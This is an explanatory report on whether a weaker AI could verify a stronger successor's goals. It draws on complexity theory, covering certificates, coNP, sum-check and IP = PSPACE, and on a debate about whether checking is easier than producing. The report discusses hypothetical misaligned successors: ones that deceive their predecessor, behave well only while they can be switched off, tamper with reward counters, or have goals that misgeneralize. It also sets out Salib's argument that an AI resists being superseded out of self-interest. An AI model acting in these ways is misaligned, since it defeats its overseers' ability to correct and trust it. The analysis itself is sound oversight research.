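# Can a weaker AI verify the goals of a stronger successor?

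## The question and the argument behind it

The question is whether an AI that is about to build a system more capable than itself, or hand its work over to one, can make sure beforehand that the new system will have the right goals. It arises in recursive self-improvement, the informal idea that an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one still. Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. Some of its best-known proofs show that a party with modest resources can check the answers of a far more powerful party, even one that may be lying. A second question is whether these results help an AI check its successor's goals.

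The mathematician I. J. Good described such a chain of machines in 1965, and for half a century it remained a thought experiment. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) reports that AI companies have now begun to pursue it without a clear framework for thinking about the outcome. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could. It trained one from that single instruction, though the result was far weaker than the system itself. AI companies have gone further. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Humans still chose the goals, and no model could yet develop its own successor unaided. Anthropic also warns that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their makers intend, could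 compound as models build their successors.

In this report, the predecessor is the weaker AI that has to decide whether to build, accept or trust a more capable one. The successor is that more capable AI, whose goals are in question. If a company asks its current model to train next year's, the current model is the predecessor and next year's is the successor.

A more capable successor would help an AI achieve almost any goal, provided the successor pursues the same goal. The predecessor cannot check this by working out what the successor will do. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the reason, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call the Vingean principle: an agent that could predict a smarter agent's actions in detail would already be as smart. *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with chess. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer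 that played Garry Kasparov, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible lines of play, and this gave them good grounds to believe that it was playing to win. A predecessor needs similarly abstract grounds for trusting its successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that it has to trust a future self "*without* being able to predict precisely" what that self will do.

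### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, draws an unexpected conclusion from this predicament. In the usual account of AI risk, any capable system with a goal will improve itself as soon as it can. Salib thinks that most systems able to do so would have good reason to hold back, because an improved AI threatens its unimproved original just as smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. (He means "want" and "fear" as metaphors. The argument needs only a system that acts as if it had such states.)

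His example is an AI that makes paper clips. If it builds a stronger system and sends it to collect steel, the successor may start dismantling the hardware the predecessor runs on. Suppose instead that the predecessor gives the successor a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores a system during training. If the formula credits each system only with the clips it makes itself, the predecessor has built a stronger competitor for the same metal. A shared tally would remove the competition, but a trained system does not necessarily pursue what its training rewarded. The predecessor's training may have given it the goal of bending metal into clips. The successor, trained on the same tally, may find that casting is faster and end up with casting as its goal. The formula would score this as progress, but it would be a dangerous failure for the predecessor, whose own goal is bending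 metal.

Researchers have observed this effect, which they call goal misgeneralization. Salib cites an AI that was rewarded only for opening locked chests and was trained in an environment where chests always outnumbered keys. When its developers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

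An AI might try to avoid these problems by changing itself instead of building a new system. In *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement*, a recorded interview (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib says that further training can shift a system's goals too. The retrained paper-clip maker, for example, might learn to tamper with the counter that records its clips.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved system, which means making sure it pursues the intended goals. He expects AIs to recognize the danger first, since that takes little more than understanding that a stronger system might have other goals. He expects alignment to come last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than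 with the right ones. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would stop at roughly human level until it had solved alignment, so Salib predicts a plateau there, "at least if the AIs have any say".

The argument depends heavily on that proviso. At present, developers decide when to train the next model. An AI that expects them to replace it soon anyway also loses less by gambling on a successor of its own, and Salib grants that humans will probably stop running obsolete models. He also rates some improvements, such as faster hardware, as fairly low-risk. Competition can also weaken the motive for restraint. Conitzer analyses a two-player game in which starting recursive self-improvement brings a benefit of 1 to whoever starts it and an expected damage of 3/2 to both players, no worse if both start than if one does. With no rival to worry about, a player would abstain, since 1 − 3/2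 is a loss. Once the other player has started, however, abstaining yields −3/2 and joining in yields −1/2. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both players abstain and one in which both start. Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code. Still, he has established only a motive for caution, and the forecast of a plateau is much less secure.

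Verification would remove the motive. As Salib says, an AI that had solved alignment could improve itself without risk, but verification requires less than solving alignment. A predecessor that does not know how to design a successor with the right goals might still be able to recognise one. It could draw up candidates, test each before running it, and discard the failures. If good candidates are as rare as Salib supposes, the search might be long, but the rejected candidates would do no harm.

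A successor's goals are "right" here if they meet the predecessor's standard, so a reliable test for them would not favour humans as such. A paper-clip maker with such a test would have no more reason to pause than a benevolent AI would, and the period in which Salib hopes humans might solve alignment first would disappear. If the first AI in the chain has good goals, however, the same test would keep its descendants to those goals.

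### Provers and verifiers

In complexity theory, a verifier is a party with limited resources that accepts or rejects a claim. A prover is the party, usually stronger and not trusted, that tries to get the claim accepted. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) includes a textbook example with a colour-blind verifier. She holds two wallets that look identical to her, and the prover claims they differ in colour. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks the prover which is which. Then she repeats the procedure.

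If the wallets really are red and green, an honest prover, meaning one with normal sight who follows the rules, will answer correctly every time, and the verifier will accept. This property, called completeness, means that an honest prover can get every true claim accepted. If the wallets are the same colour, no prover can tell whether the verifier has swapped them, so any prover has to guess. The chance of guessing right k times in a row is 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds. This property, called soundness, means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a small stated probability. The verifier can therefore become confident that the wallets differ in colour, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

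An error rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is the chance that the test passes a system it should have failed. Carlson rightly warns that this is not the chance that a system which has passed is unsafe. That chance also depends on how common unsafe candidates were to begin with.

"Limited resources" also needs a measure, and the usual one is polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if, on any input of length n, it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, or a million for thousand-digit numbers. Searching through every string of n zeros and ones takes 2ⁿ steps, which for n = 1000 is a number with 302 digits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible such book.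 The boundary is rough, since a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is useless. Still, the field relies on it because it has matched what computers can do in practice often enough.

### The hopeful argument

With these terms, the case for thinking that a predecessor could verify its successor comes down to four premises.

1. Checking is cheaper than producing. Confirming that a completed sudoku is correct takes much less work than completing it.
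2. An untrusted stronger prover can convince a weak verifier only of truths, apart from the small error that soundness allows.
3. "The successor has the right goals" can be stated in a form such proofs handle.
4. Someone can produce the proof at a feasible cost.

If all four hold, the predecessor can demand a proof, check it with the resources it has, and go ahead only if the proof passes. The prover might be the successor or whoever designed it. A successor with other goals would have every reason to lie, but soundness holds even when the prover is dishonest.

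The argument needs all four premises. Without premise 1, checking a successor could be as hard as designing one, so the check would not help the predecessor. Without premise 2, a clever enough successor could deceive the predecessor into accepting it. Without premise 3, a flawless proof could establish some related statement and leave the goals unexamined. Without premise 4, if no one has the resources to produce the proof, a careful predecessor will reject every candidate, including good ones, and stay on Salib's plateau. Premises 1 and 2 concern computation in general, and complexity theorists have worked out exact versions of both. Premises 3 and 4 concern AI systems, and a theorem about computation does not by itself establish either of them.

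Carlson has proposed applying the argument to whole chains of AIs. Each generation would verify the more powerful one after it through an interactive proof, in which the verifier questions the prover as the colour-blind woman does. A participant in an online discussion of successors suggested a variant in which the successor proposes actions and uses an interactive proof to convince its maker that each one is good.

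### What "weaker" means

A predecessor can be weaker than its successor in several ways. It may have less computing power, so it can carry out fewer steps in the time available. It may have less knowledge. If the successor has learned from laboratory results that the predecessor has never seen, no amount of computing will let the predecessor deduce whether a certain compound is toxic. Or it may have less skill and make poorer use of the same steps and facts, as a weak chess player does when given the same position and time as a strong one.

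Gaps between real models involve all of these. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved roughly a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. Extra computation may explain part of the difference, but a good part presumably comes from a better sense of what to try.

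The theorems behind premise 2 deal only with computing power. Carlson holds that interactive proofs apply to a prover whose ability exceeds the verifier's in any sense, and the wallets, where the gap is in eyesight, seem to support this. He is partly right, because soundness against provers of unlimited computing power also covers skilled and well-informed provers, since no skill helps anyone guess a hidden coin toss. But the theorems assume that the verifier is short only of time. She has the exact claim, understands it, and carries out her part without error. The colour-blind woman meets that standard, since she knows what it would mean for the wallets to differ and whether she swapped them. A predecessor that misunderstands the claim about its successor's goals, or lacks the facts it depends on, falls outside the theorems however much computing time it has.

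### Verifying the goals or verifying the outputs

Another choice is what the proof should cover. The predecessor might verify the successor's goals once and then let it act freely, or it might verify each output, such as a design or a piece of code, before it has any effect. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, draws the same distinction in terms of permission. A machine can approve another machine's judgement that one particular action is allowed. To delegate action in general, it has to affirm in advance every such judgement the other machine might ever make, which Weaver regards as considerably harder.

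Outputs are easier to check because each one is a definite object that the predecessor can examine when it arrives and need not foresee. But the predecessor must keep checking for as long as the successor produces outputs. If Deep Blue's programmers had insisted on approving every move by their own analysis, it would have played no better than they could judge. Anthropic had a similar problem with human reviewers, who became a bottleneck once its models were producing more code. Checks on outputs also miss problems. When Anthropic reviewed past incidents on claude.ai, it found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. An output can also pass a test while serving a purpose that the test does not cover.

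Verifying the successor's goals would avoid the endless checking, but it requires a claim that holds for every input, including situations that neither system has met. The claim would also have to cover whatever the successor builds next. Weaver describes one way to avoid this requirement, in which the successor is forbidden to act and is used only to prove theorems. The predecessor would benefit from the successor's greater mathematical ability, but it would still have to decide on every action itself.

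## Finding and checking: what NP does and does not promise

Premise 1 of the hopeful argument is that checking is easier than producing. Complexity theorists study this difference through two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that some procedure can answer in polynomial time, such as whether one given number divides another. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets a verifier confirm the answer in polynomial time. The certificate's length must stay within some fixed power of the question's length. When the answer is "no", no certificate passes the check.

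A verifier given the certificate 89 can confirm that 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 90 with one division, which gives 97 and no remainder. Someone without the certificate who tried the primes in order would reach 89 on the twenty-fourth attempt. The gap widens quickly as numbers get longer. If a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, checking a divisor still takes one division, while trying the primes in order takes more than 10²⁹⁶. Faster methods exist, but nobody has published one that is practical for numbers of this size.

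The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a different example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A verifier given a list of names only has to look up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a method for finding the list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. This problem is one of tens of thousands in NP that are equivalent, meaning that a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists. According to Basu and Sabin's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), most computer scientists believe that it does not, and that P and NP therefore differ.

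A certificate is the simplest proof a prover can offer a verifier: a single message, with no questions afterwards. Completeness and soundness both hold without error, and soundness doesn't depend on the prover's abilities, since even the most intelligent prover can't make 88 divide 8,633. Within NP, then, the first two premises seem to hold. But NP is by definition the class of questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that answers in general are easy to check. The predecessor needs to know whether its own question, about the successor's goals, is in NP.

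### Claims about every input

Suppose the successor is a program that reads 300 bits and quickly produces an output. Suppose also, generously, that the predecessor can tell whether any single output is harmful. Then the question "Is there an input on which the successor produces a harmful output?" is in NP. Such an input is the certificate, because the predecessor can run the successor on it and check the output.

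The predecessor, however, wants to confirm that no such input exists. This is a universal claim, meaning that it covers every input. Questions of this kind belong to coNP, the class of questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. One bad input refutes the claim that the successor always behaves well, but if the claim is true, there is no obvious evidence to hand over.

Testing every 300-bit input would settle the matter, but there are 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that ran a billion billion tests a second would need about 10⁷² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Yet 300 bits hold only about 38 characters of plain text, far less than an ordinary request to a language model. Random sampling helps if bad inputs are common. A successor that misbehaves on one input in a thousand has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 random tests. If it misbehaves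 on only a single input, such as a secret phrase, the probability that a million random tests include that input is 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵.

Nobody has proved that universal claims of this sort lack short certificates in general. Whether they do is the question of whether NP equals coNP, which is also open, although most theorists expect the classes to differ. Some universal claims do have short certificates. "No number from 2 to 88 divides 8,633" covers 87 cases, but the equation 8,633 = 89 × 97 proves it in one line once the verifier has confirmed that 89 and 97 are prime, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. Some claims about programs also have short proofs. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 never reaches 7, because it is always even. To confirm this, the verifier only has to check that 0 is even and that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number,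 and those two checks cover infinitely many steps.

Both certificates exploit some structure in the object that makes the separate cases alike. A successor may or may not have such a structure, and its membership in coNP provides no help in finding one. (Complexity theorists have also found ways to establish universal claims by questioning a prover, without a short certificate.)

### A task that is easier to do than to check

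The alignment researcher John Wentworth has objected to generalizing from NP to problems in general, and he gives a case where producing a solution is easier than checking one. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running for ever, such as one that just prints a word. But no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. Alan Turing proved this in 1936. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the result, looping for ever if the result is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The procedure would then be wrong about that program.

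Another participant in the discussion that followed thought Wentworth had been a little unfair to NP. For any fixed question, checking evidence cannot be harder than finding it, because a verifier who can find evidence can ignore what the prover sends and do the search herself. Wentworth's example compares making one object that has a property with judging any object that somebody else brings, which are different tasks. Similarly, a predecessor that designs its successor from parts it understands is like someone writing a program that prints one word. If it obtains the successor from a long training run, it is closer to someone who has to say whether a stranger's program halts.

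Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people who delegate work rarely have to judge arbitrary objects, because they can insist on good answers that are also easy to recognise. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, deciding whether it qualifies would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one that halts only if ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction, and ask for one that is easier to check.

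Applying this policy to successors gives up some completeness to keep soundness. The predecessor rejects every candidate whose goals it cannot judge, including some with the right goals. Whether this is workable depends on which candidates remain. If the only successors it can judge are barely more capable than itself, capability will rise very slowly or stay at the plateau that Salib predicts.

A theorem about software gives the policy some support, provided the designer sends an explanation with the program. Patrick Cousot, Roberto Giacobazzi and Francesco Ranzato proved in 2018 that program analysis is harder than program verification. In their terms, an analyser receives a program and must come up with a true statement about its behaviour, while a verifier receives the program and a proposed statement and only has to check it. When the list of possible statements is finite, the two tasks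 are equivalent, because an analyser can run the verifier on each one. When there are infinitely many, analysis is strictly harder. With the counter, for example, someone has to think of evenness out of infinitely many possible statements, but checking it is then routine.

The theorem does not remove Turing's limit. Rice's theorem extends that limit from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, so a verifier that never approves a false statement must sometimes fail to approve a true one. A designer can respond by writing programs that avoid the hard cases, much as Christiano proposes, but an adversary has no reason to do so.

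### When an adversary chooses the cases

Wentworth replied that rejecting borderline cases works only if the verifier can recognise them, and such an adversary would look for borderline cases that seem clear. He also doubted that everyday examples of easy checking prove much. He argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. If the penalty for missing an error were death, hardly anyone would feel competent to review.

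Christiano answered that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. He also thought that delegation does not require catching everything, since a meaningful chance of detection is enough to deter fraud, for example. He accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere in the program and a defender must check all of it. But a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm, so other AI systems could look for flaws and report them. Such a report is a certificate that the software is insecure, but a critic's failure to find a flaw does not certify that the software is secure.

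The two also disagreed about the evidence. Christiano had looked at entries in a contest for programs that appear innocent but hide an attack, and found that laypeople could recognise the attack fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. He asked for examples where they could not. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He cited the unreliability of juries, who can get a case wrong even after a lawyer exposes the flaw in the other side's argument. Christiano answered that one can look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred, and that in software a successful attack eventually shows who was right. That seems a sound way to study the problem in software, but it transfers poorly to goals, where the equivalent of a successful attack may be the disaster that the predecessor wanted to prevent.

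In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the broadest case for premise 1. He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in most of what people do, so humans could supervise AI systems doing alignment research. He cited the widespread belief that P differs from NP, but most of his examples came from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Even in academic research, which is notoriously hard to judge, reviewing a paper takes a small fraction of the work of writing it.

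These examples make it plausible that checking is often easier. They are weaker evidence that this holds for a successor that may be trying to pass the check. A match has a score, and a hidden defect in a phone will usually show up in use, at its maker's expense. But a successor with the wrong goals could behave well for as long as its predecessor can switch it off.

In 2024 Wentworth proposed that much of his disagreement with Christiano about AI comes from a single difference in how easy they think verification is. He wrote that if he changed only that assumption, handing alignment work to AIs would make complete sense to him. He also used this difference to explain their views on large bureaucracies and household appliances. Several researchers said he had misrepresented Christiano, who did not reply himself. One objected that Wentworth had replaced a comparative claim with an absolute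 one. This researcher argued that a buyer may well miss a refrigerator's flaws, but noticing them is still easier than designing a better refrigerator. Another accused Wentworth of concluding that most important properties are hard to verify because some properties are.

Wentworth denied needing the stronger claim. He argued that delegation is blocked if there is even one property that a system must have for people to survive and that they cannot verify. His candidates included strategic deception and whether the system will build a child AI. A critic responded that deception covers many behaviours, that people can test for some of them, and that each test gives some evidence about the rest. This is a fair reply for work that arrives in pieces, with a chance to correct mistakes, and Christiano's tolerance for errors looks reasonable there. Handing control to a successor is different. Partial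 evidence can lower the risk, but Wentworth is right that an unchecked property may decide the outcome.

### Where P versus NP stands

As of early December 2026 nobody has settled whether P equals NP, but AI systems have resolved two related problems within a month of each other. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that all the formula's conditions hold. Each condition has three parts, such as "x or y or not z". A list of settings that meets every condition is called a certificate. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant c above zero, every method of finding a certificate needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables.

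The exponential time hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on 16 October an internal Claude model found, without human input, a 3-SAT algorithm faster than the hypothesis allows. OpenAI independently found a similar algorithm and announced it first. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since written an 18-page elementary proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as a constant times n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

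The algorithm saves no time in practice. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, the exponent for a thousand variables is about 1,050, compared with 1,000 for trying every combination. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the details of the algorithm that it tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The result also does not improve on existing methods for some other NP problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in everyday use.

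For premise 1, the refutation means that the gap between finding and checking is smaller for very large formulas than most theorists had assumed. The new method is still far slower than checking a certificate. It also counts solutions, so in principle it could establish a universal claim by returning a count of zero. A predecessor could write "the successor misbehaves on this input" as a formula and use the method to count the inputs that satisfy it. But for any formula small enough for the predecessor to store, the method would go through the 2³⁰⁰ inputs one by one.

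The second result, VP ≠ VNP, concerns polynomials, expressions that a computer can build by adding and multiplying. For a square of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger squares have many more terms. A well-known shortcut makes the determinant quick to compute, but the permanent has no such shortcut, and computing it is as hard as counting the certificates of an NP question. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that no method limited to addition and multiplication can compute the permanent of an n-by-n square in a polynomial number of operations. Anthropic's proof gives the better bound. Its minimum number of operations grows faster than every fixed power of n but is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses.

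Leslie Valiant proposed this problem in the 1970s as an algebraic counterpart to P versus NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not carry over to ordinary computation, because methods that only add and multiply could be much weaker than general computer programs. The proof is therefore evidence for premise 1 only by analogy.

The way these results gained acceptance is more relevant to the premise, because a weak verifier confirmed something that a stronger, untrusted system produced. VP ≠ VNP is itself a universal claim, since it rules out every small enough method of a certain kind, and its certificate is a mathematical proof. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a simple program can check each step. Aaronson expects that people may need years to understand some of the recent AI proofs, but he treats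 them as correct. Lean only checks a proof against the formal statement it receives, though. Szeider had to compare OpenAI's formal statement about 3-SAT with the result the company had announced, and found that it expressed the intended result with a slightly weaker bound. Anyone who wants a proof about a successor's goals will likewise have to compare the formal statement with what they meant by "the right goals".

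Experts have revised their expectations only slightly. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) gave his confidence that P differs from NP as 97% before October, 95% after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and 96% after VP ≠ VNP. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof "is not far". On 3 December Fortnow agreed about the answer but said he does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He thinks a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, and that nobody has a good approach to that.

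A proof that P differs from NP would establish premise 1 for the hardest cases of many problems in NP. It would not show that the cases people care about are hard, and Fortnow notes that good practical solvers could still exist. It also would not determine whether NP equals coNP, which matters more to a predecessor that wants a short certificate for a universal claim.

If P turned out to equal NP and someone found a fast enough algorithm, premise 1 would fail across NP, because finding a certificate would no longer be much harder than checking one. Much of today's cryptography would fail too. But the predecessor would be better off in one respect, because it would no longer need a prover. It could search for a bad input itself, and finding none would confirm the universal claim, since every question in coNP would also be in P. The predecessor needs checking to be feasible, and it turns to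 a prover only because finding is hard.

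## Interactive proofs: questioning a stronger prover

A universal claim usually has no short certificate, so a predecessor cannot confirm one just by asking for the evidence and checking it, but it can ask questions. In the mid-1980s, theorists working independently replaced the single message of an NP proof with a conversation in which the verifier tosses coins. Premise 2 rests on results that grew out of this idea.

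### Why the questions have to be random

The wallet test works only because a coin toss decides each swap. If the colour-blind woman instead swapped the wallets every second round, a prover who knew this schedule could answer correctly without looking. Twenty correct answers would then show only that he knew the schedule.

Arora and Barak (2007) prove in *Computational Complexity* that if a verifier uses no randomness, interaction doesn't let her check any claims beyond NP. The prover can work out all the verifier's questions in advance, write down the whole exchange and send it as a certificate. The same limit holds if she uses randomness but must never accept a false claim. To check claims beyond NP, she has to tolerate a small chance of accepting a false one.

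The wallet test also has a mathematical version. Take two networks, each with 100 numbered points and some lines between them. The prover claims that no renumbering of the first network turns it into the second. The claim covers all of the more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible renumberings, and Arora and Barak give it as an example of a claim with no known short certificate. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its numbers and asks the prover which one she started from. If the claim is true, a prover that is good at comparing networks always answers correctly. If it is false, the scrambled copy could equally well have come from either network, so even an all-powerful prover is right only half the time.

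Both tests use a task that nobody can perform when the claim is false. It is hard to think of such a task for testing goals. A successor with the wrong goals may know exactly how one with the right goals would answer, and can give the same answers. The predecessor would do better to restate its claim as a statement about what the successor's program does on every input, and there is a protocol for such statements.

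### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) introduced the protocol in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* and used it to verify the permanent, which also appears in VP ≠ VNP. Other theorists soon adapted it to count the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, the ways of setting its variables to true or false that make the formula true. Thaler (2022) describes this version round by round in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*.

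The formula "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃" has eight possible assignments. Three satisfy it, the ones where x₃ is false and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is true. A verifier could count these herself, though not if the formula had 300 variables. The steps would be the same in both cases.

The first step, arithmetisation, turns the formula into a polynomial. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The example becomes

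g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃).

This equals 1 on every satisfying assignment and 0 on the others, so summing g over all eight assignments gives the count, 3. But g also has a value when x₁ is 5, which is neither true nor false. The verifier will use such values to catch a prover that lies about the count.

All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100, and results outside that range wrap round like hours on a clock. For instance, −35 becomes 66. Because 101 is prime, division also works (except by 0), and algebra behaves much as it does with ordinary numbers. Mathematicians call such a system a field.

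The prover first announces the count, 3. In the first round, it keeps x₁ as a variable, sums g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, x₁ + 1. At x₁ = 0 this equals 1, the number of satisfying assignments in which x₁ is false, and at x₁ = 1 it equals 2, the number in which x₁ is true. The verifier checks that these two values add up to the announced count.

Now suppose a prover claims a count of 4. It cannot send x₁ + 1, because 1 + 2 is not 4, so it has to send some other line, such as 2x₁ + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3. Two different lines meet at most once, so this line agrees with the true one only at 0. The verifier draws one of the field's 101 elements at random, say 5. The true line gives 6 there and the false line gives 11, so the prover now has to defend a new false claim, that g adds up to 11 over the settings of x₂ and x₃ when x₁ is 5.

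The second and third rounds repeat this step for x₂ and x₃. The table shows all three rounds for both provers, with 5, 10 and 3 as the random numbers.

| Round | Honest prover's line | Values at 0 and 1 | Lying prover's line | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Honest line there | Lying line there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2x₁ + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 − 4x₂ | 5 + 1 = 6 | x₂ + 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 10 | 66 | 15 |
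| 3 | 66 − 66x₃ | 66 + 0 = 66 | 15 − 15x₃ | 15 + 0 = 15 | 3 | 70 | 71 |

In every round, the lying prover's two values add up to its previous claim, so the verifier has no reason to object yet. After the third round, every variable has a value, and she can compute g(5, 10, 3) = (5 + 10 − 50)(1 − 3) = 70 herself. Only the honest prover's final value matches, so she rejects the lying prover's claim that the count is 4.

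The lying prover escapes detection only if, in some round, the random number is the one point where its line meets the true line. Its claims would then be true, and it could finish honestly. The chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round, so at most 3/101, or just under 3%, over three rounds. Longer formulas produce curves instead of lines, because a variable that occurs several times can be squared, cubed or raised to a higher power. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d agree at no more than d points, so for v variables and a field of size p, the verifier's chance of accepting a false count is at most vd/p. She can make this as small as she likes by choosing a larger prime.

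### From one formula to PSPACE

Suppose a predecessor has a formula in 300 variables that is true exactly on those inputs that make its successor misbehave. The successor never misbehaves if the formula has no satisfying assignments, and sum-check can verify a count of 0 like any other. The prime has to be larger than 2³⁰⁰, since modulo 101, for example, a formula with 101 satisfying assignments would also have a count of 0. If no variable appears to a power above 1,000, the chance that sum-check misses even a single bad input is at most 300 × 1,000/2³⁰⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁵. A million random tests would almost certainly miss a single bad input, because their chance of finding it is roughly that small.

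The protocol does much better than testing because it converts formulas into polynomials. Two formulas that differ on only one of 2³⁰⁰ assignments will give the same result in almost any test that uses only true and false. Over a large field, their polynomials differ at almost every point, so evaluating them at one random point will nearly always tell them apart.

Lund and colleagues write that theorists had generally believed interactive proofs could handle little more than NP, and not the hardest questions in coNP. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes how that belief collapsed within a month. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that a verifier could check the permanent by questioning several provers kept apart from one another. On 13 December, he and three colleagues announced that one prover was enough. Babai, who had helped to invent interactive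 proofs, thinks at least a dozen people then raced to find out how far the method would go. Adi Shamir was the first to announce the answer, on 26 December.

Shamir proved in *IP = PSPACE* (1992) that interactive proofs cover exactly the class PSPACE, which contains every question that some procedure can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, coNP and the counting of satisfying assignments, and most theorists believe it is far larger than NP. It also includes questions in which "there is" and "for every" alternate many times, as in asking whether there is a move for White in a game such that, for every reply by Black, there is a further move that wins. A predecessor might well want to ask a question of this form, for example whether, for every instruction, there is a response by the successor that leaves its makers able to switch it off whatever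 happens next.

To handle such questions, Shamir replaced "there is" with a sum and "for every" with a product. Each product can double the highest power in the polynomial, so after 300 products the prover might have to send a polynomial with about 2³⁰⁰ terms. Shamir avoided this by rewriting the formula so that the powers stay low. Arora and Barak describe another way, which is to replace x² with x. This changes nothing when x is 0 (false) or 1 (true), because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. A few extra rounds let the verifier check that the prover has made the replacement correctly.

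The theorem also implies that a verifier with a single prover cannot check answers to questions outside PSPACE, however capable the prover is. The reason is that, for any fixed verifier, a procedure with polynomial memory can go through all the possible conversations one at a time, reusing the same memory, and work out how often the best possible prover would succeed. Turing's halting problem is outside PSPACE, so a predecessor can ask about everything its successor does within fixed limits of time and memory, but not, in general, about everything it will ever do.

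### Why intelligence and persuasion do not help a liar

Within that limit, premise 2 holds in a strong form. The definition of soundness covers every prover, meaning any rule for choosing the next message from the conversation so far, including rules that no computer could carry out. A successor might understand its predecessor perfectly and know which arguments would sway it, but it can't use them in sum-check, because it can only send polynomials, and the verifier only adds, draws random numbers and compares. Wentworth's juries can get a case wrong because the jurors have to judge which side is more convincing, which the sum-check verifier never does.

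Thaler calls this statistical soundness, meaning soundness against provers of any power. He contrasts it with computational soundness, which holds only against provers that cannot solve certain hard problems, such as breaking a code. Many practical systems have only computational soundness. A predecessor has a particular reason to prefer statistical soundness, since it would otherwise have to judge which problems are too hard for a more capable successor.

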